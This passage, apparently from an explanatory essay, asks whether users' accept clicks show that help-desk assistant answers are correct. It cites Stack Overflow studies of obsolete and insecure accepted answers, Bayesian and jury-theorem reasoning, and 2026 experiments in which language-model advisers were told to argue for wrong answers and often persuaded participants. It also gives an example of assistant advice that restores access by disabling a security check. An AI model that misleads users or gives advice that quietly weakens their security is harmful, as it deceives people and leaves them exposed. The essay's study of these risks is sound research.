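3. The user clicked because they judged it to be true, and not because clicking was convenient.
4. The judgement holds for the people who ask later.
5. It stays true for as long as the system keeps the answer.

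If any of these five assumptions is false, the answer may still be correct, but the click is no longer a good reason to think so. If each assumption held for 90% of clicks, independently of the others, all five would hold for only 59%. There is still some reason to believe each of them.

People have to read instructions to follow them, so many users probably examine what they accept. The programmers in the Copilot study spent 22% of their time checking suggestions, more than on any other activity, including writing new code. When they accepted a suggestion before checking it, they checked it immediately afterwards about half the time. Checking therefore seems common, but users may accept an answer before they check it.

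The best argument for trusting users is that they can tell whether an answer is right. A user who tries a fix has evidence that no outside reviewer has. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tests how much such evidence is worth, using 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to a chatbot's answer. Language models revised each answer with and without seeing the objection. Google's Gemini 3 Flash resolved the issue in 89% of cases with the objection and 70% without it. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

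Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took the cases where only the revision made with the user's objection had resolved the issue, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two revisions was better. It chose the successful revision in only 34% of cases when Gemini 3 Flash had written them, and in 54% when the smaller model had. This suggests that users notice faults that a strong model overlooks even when it is shown the repaired answer. A company that replaced its users' judgement with a model's would lose that information.

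The result is less certain because a model also decided which issues counted as resolved. On the real conversations, its judgments agreed only weakly with human annotators' (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In a second test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model plant errors in good answers so that they knew what was wrong, and agreement was 0.81. Feedback still raised the share of repaired answers from 86% to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 43% to 78% for the smaller model.

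Neither test included accept clicks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed positive feedback from the real conversations and studied what happens when users object in words. The closest thing to a click in their experiments was a statement that the answer was wrong, with no explanation, which they tried on some of the planted errors. It produced about a third as much improvement as a full explanation. An accept click may well carry less information than that statement, because someone who objects has usually noticed something, such as an error message, while someone who accepts an answer before trying it has only read it. Separate experiments have to address how well people can find a mistake by reading.

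Trying an answer doesn't reveal every fault. If an assistant's advice restores remote access by switching off a security check, the user sees that access is back and has no reason to look further.

At a help desk, convenient answers are mostly correct. An employee who wants to work from home gains nothing from false instructions and will soon find out if they don't work. But people may click to accept a wrong answer out of politeness, or because clicking brings a separate benefit, such as an end to the reminders. They may also accept a wrong answer that is convenient because it works. For instance, sharing a colleague's login would restore access faster than any of the five steps.

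An answer that works for one employee can fail for another, even at the same company. One user's judgement is extended to later askers because employees of one company use the same sign-in page and run into the same problems. But suppose one employee has a tablet registered as well as the old phone. This employee deletes the old phone at step three, confirms the next sign-in on the tablet, registers the new phone and clicks accept. The employee tested the answer and judged it honestly. The next person, who has only the old phone registered, follows the same steps and is locked out.

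Don-Yehiya and colleagues faced this problem when they prepared their real conversations. One user had asked for a pasta recipe and later objected that it should be vegan, which is no reason to give everyone a vegan recipe. They used a model to judge whether each piece of feedback should apply to all future users with the same question, and it classified 47.9% as applying to everyone. A human annotator checked 165 of these judgments and agreed with 86%. The 47.9% figure may not hold for accept clicks, since people may be more likely to object when their situation is unusual. But it does show that feedback can be accurate about one person's needs and still be a poor guide to other people's.

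Many answers stay correct over time. A company also knows when it changes its own sign-in procedure, so if someone remembers that the affected entries exist, it can in principle withdraw them the same day.

### What the accepted mark means on Stack Overflow

On Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions, the person who asked a question can accept one answer, which then gets a check mark. The site offers years of evidence on whether an answer that one person accepted also works for other people and keeps working.

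Stack Overflow's operators describe the accepted mark as a sign that an answer helped the asker, and have never described it as a certificate of correctness. The site's blog post *why cant i accept my own answer* (2008), from its first year, says that accepting is optional and calls it "a little informal 'thank you'" to whoever wrote the answer the asker found most helpful. It adds that the community may disagree with the choice. The help page *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?* says that the asker received an answer that "worked for them personally", and that acceptance is not meant to be definitive or final. Accepting someone else's answer also earns the asker two points of reputation, the site's public score, and gives the answer's author fifteen.

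Other official wording puts more emphasis on the asker's belief. Stack Overflow's *What should I do when someone answers my question?* tells askers to choose the answer "you believe is the best solution to your problem". *Accepted answers*, a user's post on the network's discussion site, pointed out that the label on the mark called the accepted answer the "best answer", while the site's About page said it need not be the best.

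Other forums define acceptance differently. Microsoft warns that an accepted answer on its question-and-answer site "is not always the best or final answer". The support forum described in Thomson Reuters' *Resolving Questions with Suggested and Accepted Answers*, however, presents accepted replies as "confirmed as correct". The official meanings of acceptance therefore range from satisfaction to something close to endorsement. Most users probably never read these pages and accept answers for the same mix of reasons on every site.

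The asker's choice can also affect what everyone else reads. According to the FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange, the discussion site for Stack Overflow and its sister sites, most sites in the network pin the accepted answer to the top of the page, though Stack Overflow does not. Baker (2020), in *Accepted Answer?*, objected to giving the first person to ask a special right to "bless a particular answer", because Stack Overflow set out to build a permanent collection useful to many people. A help desk that promotes an answer after one click gives its first asker even more power, because later users may never see an alternative.

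### Accepted answers that were out of date

Programming languages and tools change often, so Stack Overflow is a demanding test of whether accepted answers stay true. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched for answers with a comment containing "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". They excluded cases where the question or an answer used the same word, which left 52,177 answers and their comments. They checked a sample of 669 by hand and found that 75% were obsolete.

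Of the 52,177 answers, 44.1% were accepted, so an accepted answer can still be out of date. The figure does not show that accepted answers go out of date more often than others, because Zhang and colleagues do not report what share of all answers on the site are accepted. People may also read accepted answers more and so notice more of their faults.

Commenters pointed out the problem within 24 hours of posting in 58.4% of cases, which suggests that most of these answers were already obsolete when they were written. Those that were accepted were accepted mainly because the asker could not easily tell that they were obsolete. An asker whose program runs has little reason to notice that it relies on a function that the language's developers plan to remove.

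Users usually did little after someone pointed out the problem. Zhang and colleagues read 669 confirmed cases and found that users updated the answer in 20.5% of them and added a new answer in 6.3%. The average delay was 118 days. They also looked for askers who had moved the accepted mark to a better answer, and found none. That is surprising for a set this large, and the public records may not capture every change. But Stack Overflow warns on its help page that askers might not change their choice when a better answer comes along.

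The scale of the problem is harder to judge. The flagged answers made up only about 0.2% of the roughly 23 million on the site at the time. Even for node.js, the topic with the highest rate, the figure was 0.36%. These are minimum figures, since they include only answers on which someone left a comment with one of the four terms. A different search by Zhang and colleagues suggests that this method missed many answers. They found 10,793 that cited internet standards since replaced by newer ones, and users had updated only 611 of them.

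An obsolete answer can still be right for some readers. Zhang and colleagues judged that 63.8% of the obsolete answers they read closely would still work for people with older software. Deleting such an answer would harm those readers, but leaving it unmarked would mislead everyone else. A help desk has the same problem when half of a company has moved to a new sign-in system. It would need to record which system each answer applies to, and an accept click doesn't record that.

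Askers were more likely than others to report errors that appeared when they ran the code, probably because they were the ones who ran it. But they pointed out only 20.5% of the obsolete answers. People who had never taken part in the discussion pointed out 38.2%, the largest share of any group.

### Accepted answers that were insecure

Security is a good test of whether acceptance reflects faults that users cannot see, because insecure code often does what the asker wanted and harms someone else later. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, studied Stack Overflow answers with Java code for tasks such as encrypting data and connecting safely to a server. They selected code that appeared in similar form more than once and labelled it by hand against a list of known bad practices, which gave them 785 secure and 644 insecure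 answers.

Askers had accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones. Of the accepted answers, 45% were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample. In this sample, the accepted mark was therefore practically useless for telling whether an answer was secure.

For example, an app may refuse to connect to a server because it can't verify the server's certificate, the digital document that proves the server's identity. A few lines of code can make the app trust every certificate, which removes both the error and the protection. The largest group of insecure answers was 32 versions of this advice, and askers accepted 13 of them. One answer included a warning, six had a comment about the danger, and the other 25 had neither. The largest group of secure answers was about logging in to Facebook. Most of its 65 versions did not solve the asker's problem, and askers accepted only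 18. In both groups, askers seem to have accepted what worked for them, as they are invited to do on the help page.

Chen and colleagues also report that insecure answers had higher average scores from users' votes than secure ones (14, compared with 5), and that their pages had about twice as many views (roughly 36,500, compared with 18,700). These figures are weak evidence that programmers prefer insecure advice. The difference in scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.97), and a few very popular answers can pull up an average. The difference in views was significant, but Chen and colleagues classify its size as negligible. Insecure answers also tended to be slightly older, which gave them more time to collect votes and views. The evidence better supports the conclusion that votes, views and acceptance do not separate secure answers from insecure ones.

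Some of these askers probably made a reasonable choice. Several of the insecure answers from 2008 and 2009 relied on MD5, which computes a digital fingerprint of a file or message, or on an early version of the standard for encrypted connections. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers found both to be broken in 2011 and 2012. An expert could have checked such an answer against everything known in 2009 and accepted it, and it would still be marked as accepted after the flaws were found.

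*Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeated several earlier studies on newer data. In one of these studies, Hong and colleagues had used an automatic tool on answers with C, C++ and Android code and found no real difference between accepted and other answers. The tool flagged 1.67% of the accepted answers as insecure and 1.99% of the others. On the newer data, the figures were 7.72% and 6.61%, so accepted answers at first seem worse than the rest.

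This reversal is weak evidence about the answers' security. Jallow and Bugiel checked the tool's results by hand and found that only 11% of the flagged answers they examined were insecure, so most of the answers counted in the two percentages are false alarms. The tool also looks for certain kinds of changes in an answer's editing history, so if users edit accepted answers more heavily, it will flag more of them whether or not they are less secure. Zhang and colleagues found such a pattern among obsolete answers. Users had edited 30.7% of the accepted ones after a comment about the problem, compared with 24.8% of the others.

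The tool flagged 2.9% of all answers in the newer data but more than 6% of both accepted and other answers, which is possible only if the percentages have different bases. Jallow and Bugiel's significance test compares the old results with the new ones, not accepted answers with the rest. They describe the rate for accepted answers as higher in their text, but describe the two rates as "very similar" in their summary table. The replication gives no reason to think that accepted answers are safer than others, and little reason to think that they are more dangerous.

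Rates of insecure code also depend heavily on the programming language and the date of the data. Jallow and Bugiel repeated another study, on Python, using data released four years later, and the share of accepted answers with insecure code fell from 9.8% to 2.2%. None of these percentages is a reliable estimate of how many accepted answers in a company's own store would be wrong.

Security is also only one part of correctness. None of these studies measured how often accepted code did what the asker wanted, and acceptance could be a good guide to that even if it carried no information about security. Askers can't see a security flaw by running the code, so these results come from close to the worst case for acceptance as a correctness label. They are most relevant to help-desk answers that appear to work, such as the phone-replacement steps when the employee also has a tablet.

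Answers written by people are an imperfect stand-in for generated ones. An asker on Stack Overflow can often choose between several answers and can usually run the code, whereas a help-desk user typically gets one answer and may know little about the subject. But employees of the same company use the same systems, so one person's success with an answer should be a better guide to the next person's than it is among programmers worldwide.

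On Stack Overflow, people other than the asker can also comment on an accepted answer, and they wrote most of the warnings that Zhang and colleagues collected. If a help desk offers only an accept button, an employee who gets locked out while following an answer can decline to accept it but cannot warn the next person.

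## How much a click tells about correctness

An accept click is like a positive result from an imperfect medical test. Users accept most correct answers and some wrong ones, just as the test comes back positive for most people who have the disease and some who don't. How much a click raises the chance that an answer is correct depends on three numbers: the share of all answers that are correct, $p$; the share of correct answers that users accept, or true accept rate, $a_1$; and the share of wrong answers that users accept, or false accept rate, $a_0$.

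### From accept rates to the accuracy of accepted answers

Correct answers that users accept make up a share $p\,a_1$ of all answers, and wrong answers that they accept make up $(1-p)\,a_0$. The correct share of accepted answers is therefore

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to work out how likely it is that a patient who tests positive has the disease.

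Suppose a help desk gives 10,000 answers in a month, and 80% of them are correct. Users accept 90% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. These rates are invented, and only experiments with people can show how realistic the 60% is.

| | Accepted | Not accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7,200 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Wrong | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Total | 8,400 | 1,600 | 10,000 |

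Users accept 8,400 answers, of which 1,200 are wrong. Accuracy is 80% among all answers and 85.7% among accepted ones, so if the system stored every accepted answer, one in seven stored answers would be wrong.

Before anyone clicks, the odds that an answer is correct are four to one. Users are 1.5 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one (0.9 divided by 0.6), so the odds among accepted answers are six to one. Acceptance always multiplies the odds by $a_1/a_0$. If users accepted wrong answers as often as correct ones, this ratio would be 1, and a click would provide no information about correctness. For 99% of accepted answers to be correct, users who accepted 90% of the correct answers could accept no more than 3.6% of the wrong ones.

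Because a click multiplies the odds that an answer is correct, accepted answers are less reliable where the system is often wrong. If only 40% of 10,000 answers were correct, and users still accepted 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, they would accept 3,600 of each, so half of the accepted answers would be wrong.

A good average can hide a group of questions like this. The month in the table could consist of 8,000 routine questions that the system answers with 90% accuracy and 2,000 hard ones that it answers with 40% accuracy. The hard questions would then supply about a sixth of the accepted answers but 720 of the 1,200 accepted errors. They are also likely to be the questions that the documentation doesn't cover, such as how to replace a phone, and a company has most reason to store new answers to those. The calculation may understate the problem, because it assumes that users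 spot errors equally well on hard and routine questions.

Even with a much better test than a click, most positive results can be false when the condition is rare. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, describe a farm in a part of England where cattle rarely have tuberculosis. One of its 118 animals tested positive on a skin test, from which they estimate that just under 1% of the herd was infected. If another animal then tested positive on a blood test that detects 91% of infected animals and wrongly flags 3.5% of healthy ones, the chance that it was infected would be only about 20%. The positive blood test multiplies the odds of infection by 26, while the click multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 1.5.

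### What further clicks add

A system can wait until several people have accepted an answer. Suppose users' errors are independent, so that once we know whether an answer is correct, one person's click doesn't help predict the next person's. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 1.5. If all three people who see an answer accept it, the probability that it is correct is 93.1%, rising to 99.6% after ten acceptances in a row.

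This reasoning is closely related to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If all jurors have the same probability of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, votes can be dependent even if the voters don't influence one another. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, and if a witness lied convincingly, many of them will make the same error. Employees who have never met can also make the same error if they read the same five steps and none knows the company's rule about deleting phones.

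Suppose half of the 2,000 wrong answers are obvious errors, which users accept 30% of the time. The other half are plausible, and users accept them 90% of the time, as often as correct answers. The average false accept rate is still 60%, so the first click is exactly as strong evidence of correctness as before, but later clicks are much weaker evidence.

| Acceptances in a row | Correct if errors are independent | Correct if half the wrong answers are plausible |
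|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 93.1% | 88.5% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 88.9% |

Three acceptances remove nearly all of the obvious errors, leaving 27 of the 1,000. But 729 of the 1,000 plausible wrong answers also pass, the same proportion as of the correct ones. Further clicks can't change the balance between 8,000 correct answers and 1,000 plausible wrong ones, so accuracy never rises above 8,000 out of 9,000, or 88.9%. In general, if a share $h$ of the wrong answers is plausible, the ceiling is

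$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,h}$$

For the hard questions, with $p = 0.4$ and half of the wrong answers plausible, it is 57.1%.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved a similar result for juries. As the jury grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1. They conclude that even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, since adding jurors only makes the jury's reading of its evidence more reliable.

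The ceiling is strict only if users accept plausible wrong answers exactly as often as correct ones. If users accepted 85% of the plausible wrong answers they saw and 90% of the correct ones, a system that also recorded who saw an answer and didn't accept it could eventually tell the two apart. Once the obvious errors were gone, raising the system's confidence in a typical correct answer from 88.9% to 99% would take about 230 viewers. An average project on IBM's help-desk platform would have needed about two years to show search results to that many people, even if they all had the same problem.

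An acceptance adds more when it rests on different evidence from earlier acceptances. Lewis and Torgerson similarly would treat diagnostic tests as independent only if the tests rely on different biology. At the help desk, one person who follows the phone-replacement steps with a single registered phone will discover the fault in step three, which ten more people who only read the steps would probably miss.

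### Why the acceptance rate cannot reveal accuracy

All of these calculations start from known values of $p$, $a_1$ and $a_0$. A help desk's log shows none of them. It shows only the overall acceptance rate, $A$, which combines all three:

$$A = p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0$$

This is one equation with three unknowns, so very different help desks can have the same acceptance rate. In each of the following cases, users accept 84% of answers.

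| All answers correct ($p$) | Correct answers accepted ($a_1$) | Wrong answers accepted ($a_0$) | Accepted answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 96.4% |
| 80% | 90% | 60% | 85.7% |
| 60% | 84% | 84% | 60.0% |
| 40% | 90% | 80% | 42.9% |

A manager who sees "84% accepted" on a dashboard can't tell which row describes the company. Ten times as many clicks would only measure the 84% more precisely. Statisticians have the same difficulty when they have one imperfect test and no reliable one to compare it with. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* shows that testing $n$ patients once each gives $n$ results but leaves $n + 2$ unknowns, which are whether each patient is ill and the test's two error rates. The analyst therefore needs outside information, and the answer depends on what that information is.

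Several tests on each patient can solve the problem under certain conditions. Lewis and Torgerson show that three independent tests on one population have eight possible patterns of results, which give seven independent counts, as many as there are unknowns. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) cites earlier work that also requires at least three informative labels for each item, though its own result is less optimistic. A help desk that showed each answer to three users might therefore hope to work out $p$, $a_1$ and $a_0$ from the pattern of their clicks.

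Plausible wrong answers make this method overestimate how likely an accepted answer is to be correct. In the month when 80% of answers are correct, 10% are plausible errors and 10% are obvious errors, users accept 90% of the first two groups and 30% of the third. The clicks have the same distribution as those from the help desk in the top row of the table, where 90% of answers are correct. An analyst who assumed independent errors would get a perfect fit and conclude that an answer with three acceptances is 99.6% likely to be correct. The true figure is 88.5%, and collecting more clicks would not reveal the error.

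The company therefore needs an audit, in which someone checks a random sample of answers against evidence other than user clicks, for example by trying the steps on a test account. If the sample includes answers that users didn't accept, it provides estimates of all three unknowns. The company can then also estimate accuracy in later months from the acceptance rate alone, by rearranging the equation:

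$$p = \frac{A - a_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

With the rates from the example, this is (0.84 − 0.6) / (0.9 − 0.6), which gives 80%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this 1978 correction for tests in which one language model grades another's answers. Developers often report the share of answers the judge marks correct as if it were the true accuracy. Lee and colleagues show that if a judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones, the raw share is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%. The bias can be large when accuracy is low, as in the example with hard questions, where users accept 72% of the answers although only 40% are correct.

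The correction works badly when users accept wrong answers almost as often as right ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when its denominator, here $a_1 - a_0$, is small. In the example the difference is 0.3, so an error of one percentage point in the acceptance rate shifts the estimated accuracy by about three points. If users accepted 85% of wrong answers, the same error would shift it by twenty points.

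The accept rates may also differ between groups of users and kinds of question. Lewis and Torgerson stress that a diagnostic test has no fixed accuracy, because its error rates depend on the population, and they advise considerable caution about manufacturers' figures. A company that measured its accept rates on questions about printers would have little reason to use them for questions about account security. With mismatched rates, the formula sometimes gives an impossible accuracy, below zero or above 100%, but it can also give a wrong estimate that looks reasonable.

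A company that only wants to know how many of its accepted answers are wrong can check a random sample of them instead of using the formula. The sample size depends on how precise an estimate the company needs.

### Why a missing click is not a rejection

A missing click is also an unreliable sign that an answer is wrong. In the month of 10,000 answers, users left 1,600 without a click, and half of those were correct.

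In that example, users also clicked very often. Suppose instead that only one in ten of those who would have clicked does so, whether the answer is right or wrong. The number of accepted answers falls to 840, but 85.7% of them are still correct, because both accept rates have fallen by the same factor. Of the 9,160 answers without a click, 7,280 (79.5%) are correct. That is almost the same share as for all answers, so a missing click now gives almost no information about correctness. A system that counted it as a rejection would mark these 7,280 correct answers as wrong.

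Users' willingness to click also varies with the kind of answer. Someone who asks whether the office is open on Friday reads "yes" and leaves, but a user may copy a long procedure or accept it to find it again later. A system that ranked answers by acceptance rate would therefore favour procedures over short replies for reasons unrelated to quality.

Designers of search engines dealt with both problems two decades ago. Some early systems treated a click on a search result as an endorsement of the page. Joachims, Granka and colleagues tested this assumption in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005). They tracked students' eye movements during Google searches and asked other people to judge how relevant each result looked. The students looked at the top two results almost equally often but clicked far more on the first. When a student clicked only one of the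 two, the click went to the more relevant result in 19 of 20 cases if that result was ranked first, but in only 2 of 7 if it was ranked second. These numbers are small, but the students also favoured the first position when the researchers secretly swapped the two results. The researchers concluded that people's trust in the search engine's ranking affected their clicks.

The quality of the other results also affected what students clicked. When the researchers reversed the whole list, putting the best results last, students clicked less often, and on less relevant results on average. People at a help desk might similarly settle for a worse answer when the assistant rarely offers a good one. The false accept rate would then change with the system's accuracy, so a company could not measure it once and treat it as fixed.

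Joachims and colleagues found a better use for the same clicks by treating them as comparisons between results. If a student skipped the second result and clicked the third, the researchers inferred only that the third looked better than the second. These comparisons agreed with the human judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, not far below the 89.5% agreement between judges. A missing click is informative here because the student had probably seen the skipped result before choosing another. A help desk that shows a single answer cannot make such comparisons. Even if it showed two, a preference for one would not mean that either was correct.

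### Separating preference from the act of giving feedback

A recent method tries to estimate what silent users thought. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, want to train a reward model, which predicts how much users will like a response, from actions such as copying. They treat a copy as the product of two variables that are each 0 or 1:

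$$Y = Y^{*} \cdot T$$

$Y^{*}$ is 1 if the user has a positive preference for the response, $T$ is 1 if the user is disposed to act on such a preference, and $Y$ is 1 if the log shows a copy. The log shows a copy only when $Y^{*}$ and $T$ are both 1, so the other three combinations look the same in the log.

| User's preference | Disposed to act | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Yes | Copy |
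| Positive | No | No copy |
| Negative | Yes | No copy |
| Negative | No | No copy |

ImplicitRM trains one estimator for preference and another for the tendency to act. When a user doesn't copy a response, it uses both to calculate the probability of each of the three combinations of preference and action that could explain this. For example, suppose the estimators give a response an 80% chance of being liked and a 50% chance that the user would act. The chance of seeing no copy is then 60%, with 40 percentage points from users who liked the response but didn't act and 20 from users who didn't like it. The method therefore counts the response as two-thirds liked and one-third disliked, while a simpler method would count it as entirely disliked. ImplicitRM then updates both estimators and repeats the calculation.

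Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased training objective if the estimated probabilities of the combinations are correct. That condition is hard to meet, because the log directly records only how often users copy. If users copy a certain kind of response 40% of the time, perhaps 80% like it and half of those copy it, or perhaps 40% like it and all of them copy it. As with the acceptance rate, one observed number has to determine more than one unknown, and the proof doesn't establish that training will find the right explanation.

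In the experiments, the method recovered preferences better than the alternatives. Wang, Yang and colleagues took three public datasets in which people or models had rated responses, converted the ratings into positive or negative labels, and simulated which positive responses users would copy. They then scored each reward model's predictions against the original labels using $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

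| Dataset | Rating used as preference | No copy counted as dislike | Best earlier method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | Overall score from GPT-4 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from not treating a user's inaction as dislike, which earlier methods also avoid. The new method scores 0.03 or 0.04 higher than the best of them. Its advantage over the simplest approach is greatest when few users act. On UltraFeedback, the gap in $R^2$ was about 0.65 when the log recorded a copy for only 10% of the positive responses, and 0.10 when it recorded one for 90%. A help desk with a rarely used accept button would be closer to the 10% case.

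The corrected reward model was also more useful for training. A chatbot trained with it responded safely to 93% of the harmful requests in one test, compared with 84% for a chatbot trained with the simplest approach. A language model rated the responses for safety.

These experiments simulated users' copying and treated every copy as a sign of a positive preference. Wang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and leave accidental clicks to later work. The assumption also excludes employees who click accept to stop a daily reminder, or who copy the steps to ask a technician whether the steps are right.

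Even without such cases, the method estimates whether users like a response, and people can like a false one. HelpSteer has separate ratings for correctness, but Wang, Yang and colleagues chose helpfulness as the preference to recover. On a help desk's log, a perfect version of the method would find the satisfied users who never clicked. These would include everyone who found the phone-replacement steps clear, so the method would count them as further support for an answer that locks people out of their accounts.

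## Whether people can tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one

The help desk whose users accept 60% of wrong answers is an invented example. Experiments can get closer to a real figure by giving people answers that researchers know to be right or wrong and recording which ones they adopt. Researchers ran several such experiments with AI advisers in 2026. The participants had no accept button, so none of the results is strictly a false accept rate. But the experiments do test two of the assumptions behind using acceptance as a correctness label, namely that users examine an answer and that they can judge whether it is right.

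### An adviser that was always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with more than 900 people. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were. One question asked which has the smoother surface, a billiard ball or an exact scale model of the Earth of the same size. Participants then discussed five of their questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. The researchers warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct and asked them to think critically.

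In the third experiment, with 420 students, the adviser argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, which was the test, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Only half of the students learned the right answer after each conversation. The table shows how many of the students who talked with the adviser switched to the wrong answer in the fifth conversation.

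| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, students apparently failed to notice that the bad adviser was bad, or noticed and followed it anyway. The difference between 48% and 38% was not statistically significant, so it does not show that they preferred the bad adviser. With feedback, they learned to tell the two advisers apart.

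The 67% is less reassuring than it looks because every student in the table began with the right answer. Two thirds of those who had seen the adviser prove reliable gave up a correct answer on its advice. A help-desk assistant that is usually right resembles this adviser. Its good record gives users a reason to trust it, but may also lead them to accept a larger share of its wrong answers.

Jones and colleagues also varied whether the adviser argued for the right answer or the wrong one. The next table shows how many participants switched after initially disagreeing with the adviser. The ratio in the last column corresponds to $a_1/a_0$ for clicks.

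| Conversations | Switched to a right answer | Switched to a wrong answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adviser, participants unsure of their answer (first experiment) | 76% | 82% | 0.93 |
| AI adviser, first and last conversations from all experiments where the comparison was fair | 81% | 71% | 1.14 |
| AI adviser, last conversation (fourth experiment) | 78% | 63% | 1.24 |
| Human adviser, last conversation (fourth experiment) | 65% | 33% | 1.97 |

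The top row is the closest match to a help desk, where an employee who asks how to replace a phone usually has no firm answer in mind. The participants in that row had an average confidence of 21%, and the AI adviser convinced them of wrong answers about as easily as right ones. With the ratio in the second row, if 80% of a help desk's answers were correct, 82% of its accepted answers would be correct.

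More confident people gave up their answers less often, mainly when they were right. Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were 90% sure of a right answer gave it up 60% of the time, compared with 77% for people equally sure of a wrong answer. At 50% confidence, the rates were 82% for right answers and 83% for wrong ones.

In the fourth experiment, other participants played the adviser in some conversations, and people resisted their false arguments much better than the AI's. The AI's messages were about four times as long and used far more mathematics. The truth advantage did not differ significantly between human and AI advisers, so the experiment only weakly suggests that people judge human answers better than generated ones. If they do, the evidence from Stack Overflow, where people wrote the answers, overstates how reliably an accept click on a chatbot's answer indicates that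 it is correct.

Some students in the third experiment got no argument, just a line stating which answer was correct. Only 17% of them switched in the final test. In the earlier rounds without feedback, however, students were no more likely to follow this kind of hint when it was true (25%) than when it was false (32%). They ignored most hints, true or false, so a low false accept rate is not enough to show that users can tell right from wrong.

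### Answers in place of "I don't know"

Jones and colleagues made everyone choose an answer, but a real user who is still unsure can choose not to accept one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still hold back when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered these questions incorrectly. Participants typed their own answers and could always decline to answer.

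People without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in the second. Those who could ask it for advice declined 6% and 3%.

The next experiment, with 812 people, added a confidence rating after each answer. Half of the participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining.

| | No AI, no stakes | AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, stakes |
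|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Declined | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Wrong (the remainder) | 55% | 89% | 46% | 81% |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

Without stakes, access to the AI raised the share of wrong answers from 55% to 89%. About half of that increase came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer, and half from people who would have been right. Yet their confidence more than doubled. An employee who felt 76% sure of an answer would presumably be willing to click accept.

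It is harder to say how often participants adopted the wrong advice, because someone could ignore it and still be wrong. Wrong answers increased by 34 percentage points, so the advice must have changed the outcome for at least 34% of the questions, and people can't have adopted it for much more than 89%. The false accept rate of 60% in the example is within this range, but so are much lower and much higher rates.

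Having money at stake helped a little. Participants asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 and got more answers right, but they hardly declined more often. Marcoccia and colleagues wondered whether people had forgotten about the payment, so in the fourth experiment they reminded participants of it before every question. With AI available, the share of questions participants declined then rose from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% among people who had the same stakes and no AI.

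In the last experiment the advice appeared automatically, as an assistant's answer does at a help desk. Participants with nothing at stake got 7% of the questions right when they saw the advice and 27% when they didn't. Putting ten cents at stake raised the score of those who saw the advice to 14%. Someone who could lose a day's work to a locked account has more at stake and might check more carefully, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not test stakes of that size.

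### Money combined with prompt feedback

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They gave 1,372 people an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, and secretly varied whether the AI's help was accurate. Kyle Orland, quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, reports that participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. The 73.2% is perhaps the closest figure in these experiments to a false accept rate.

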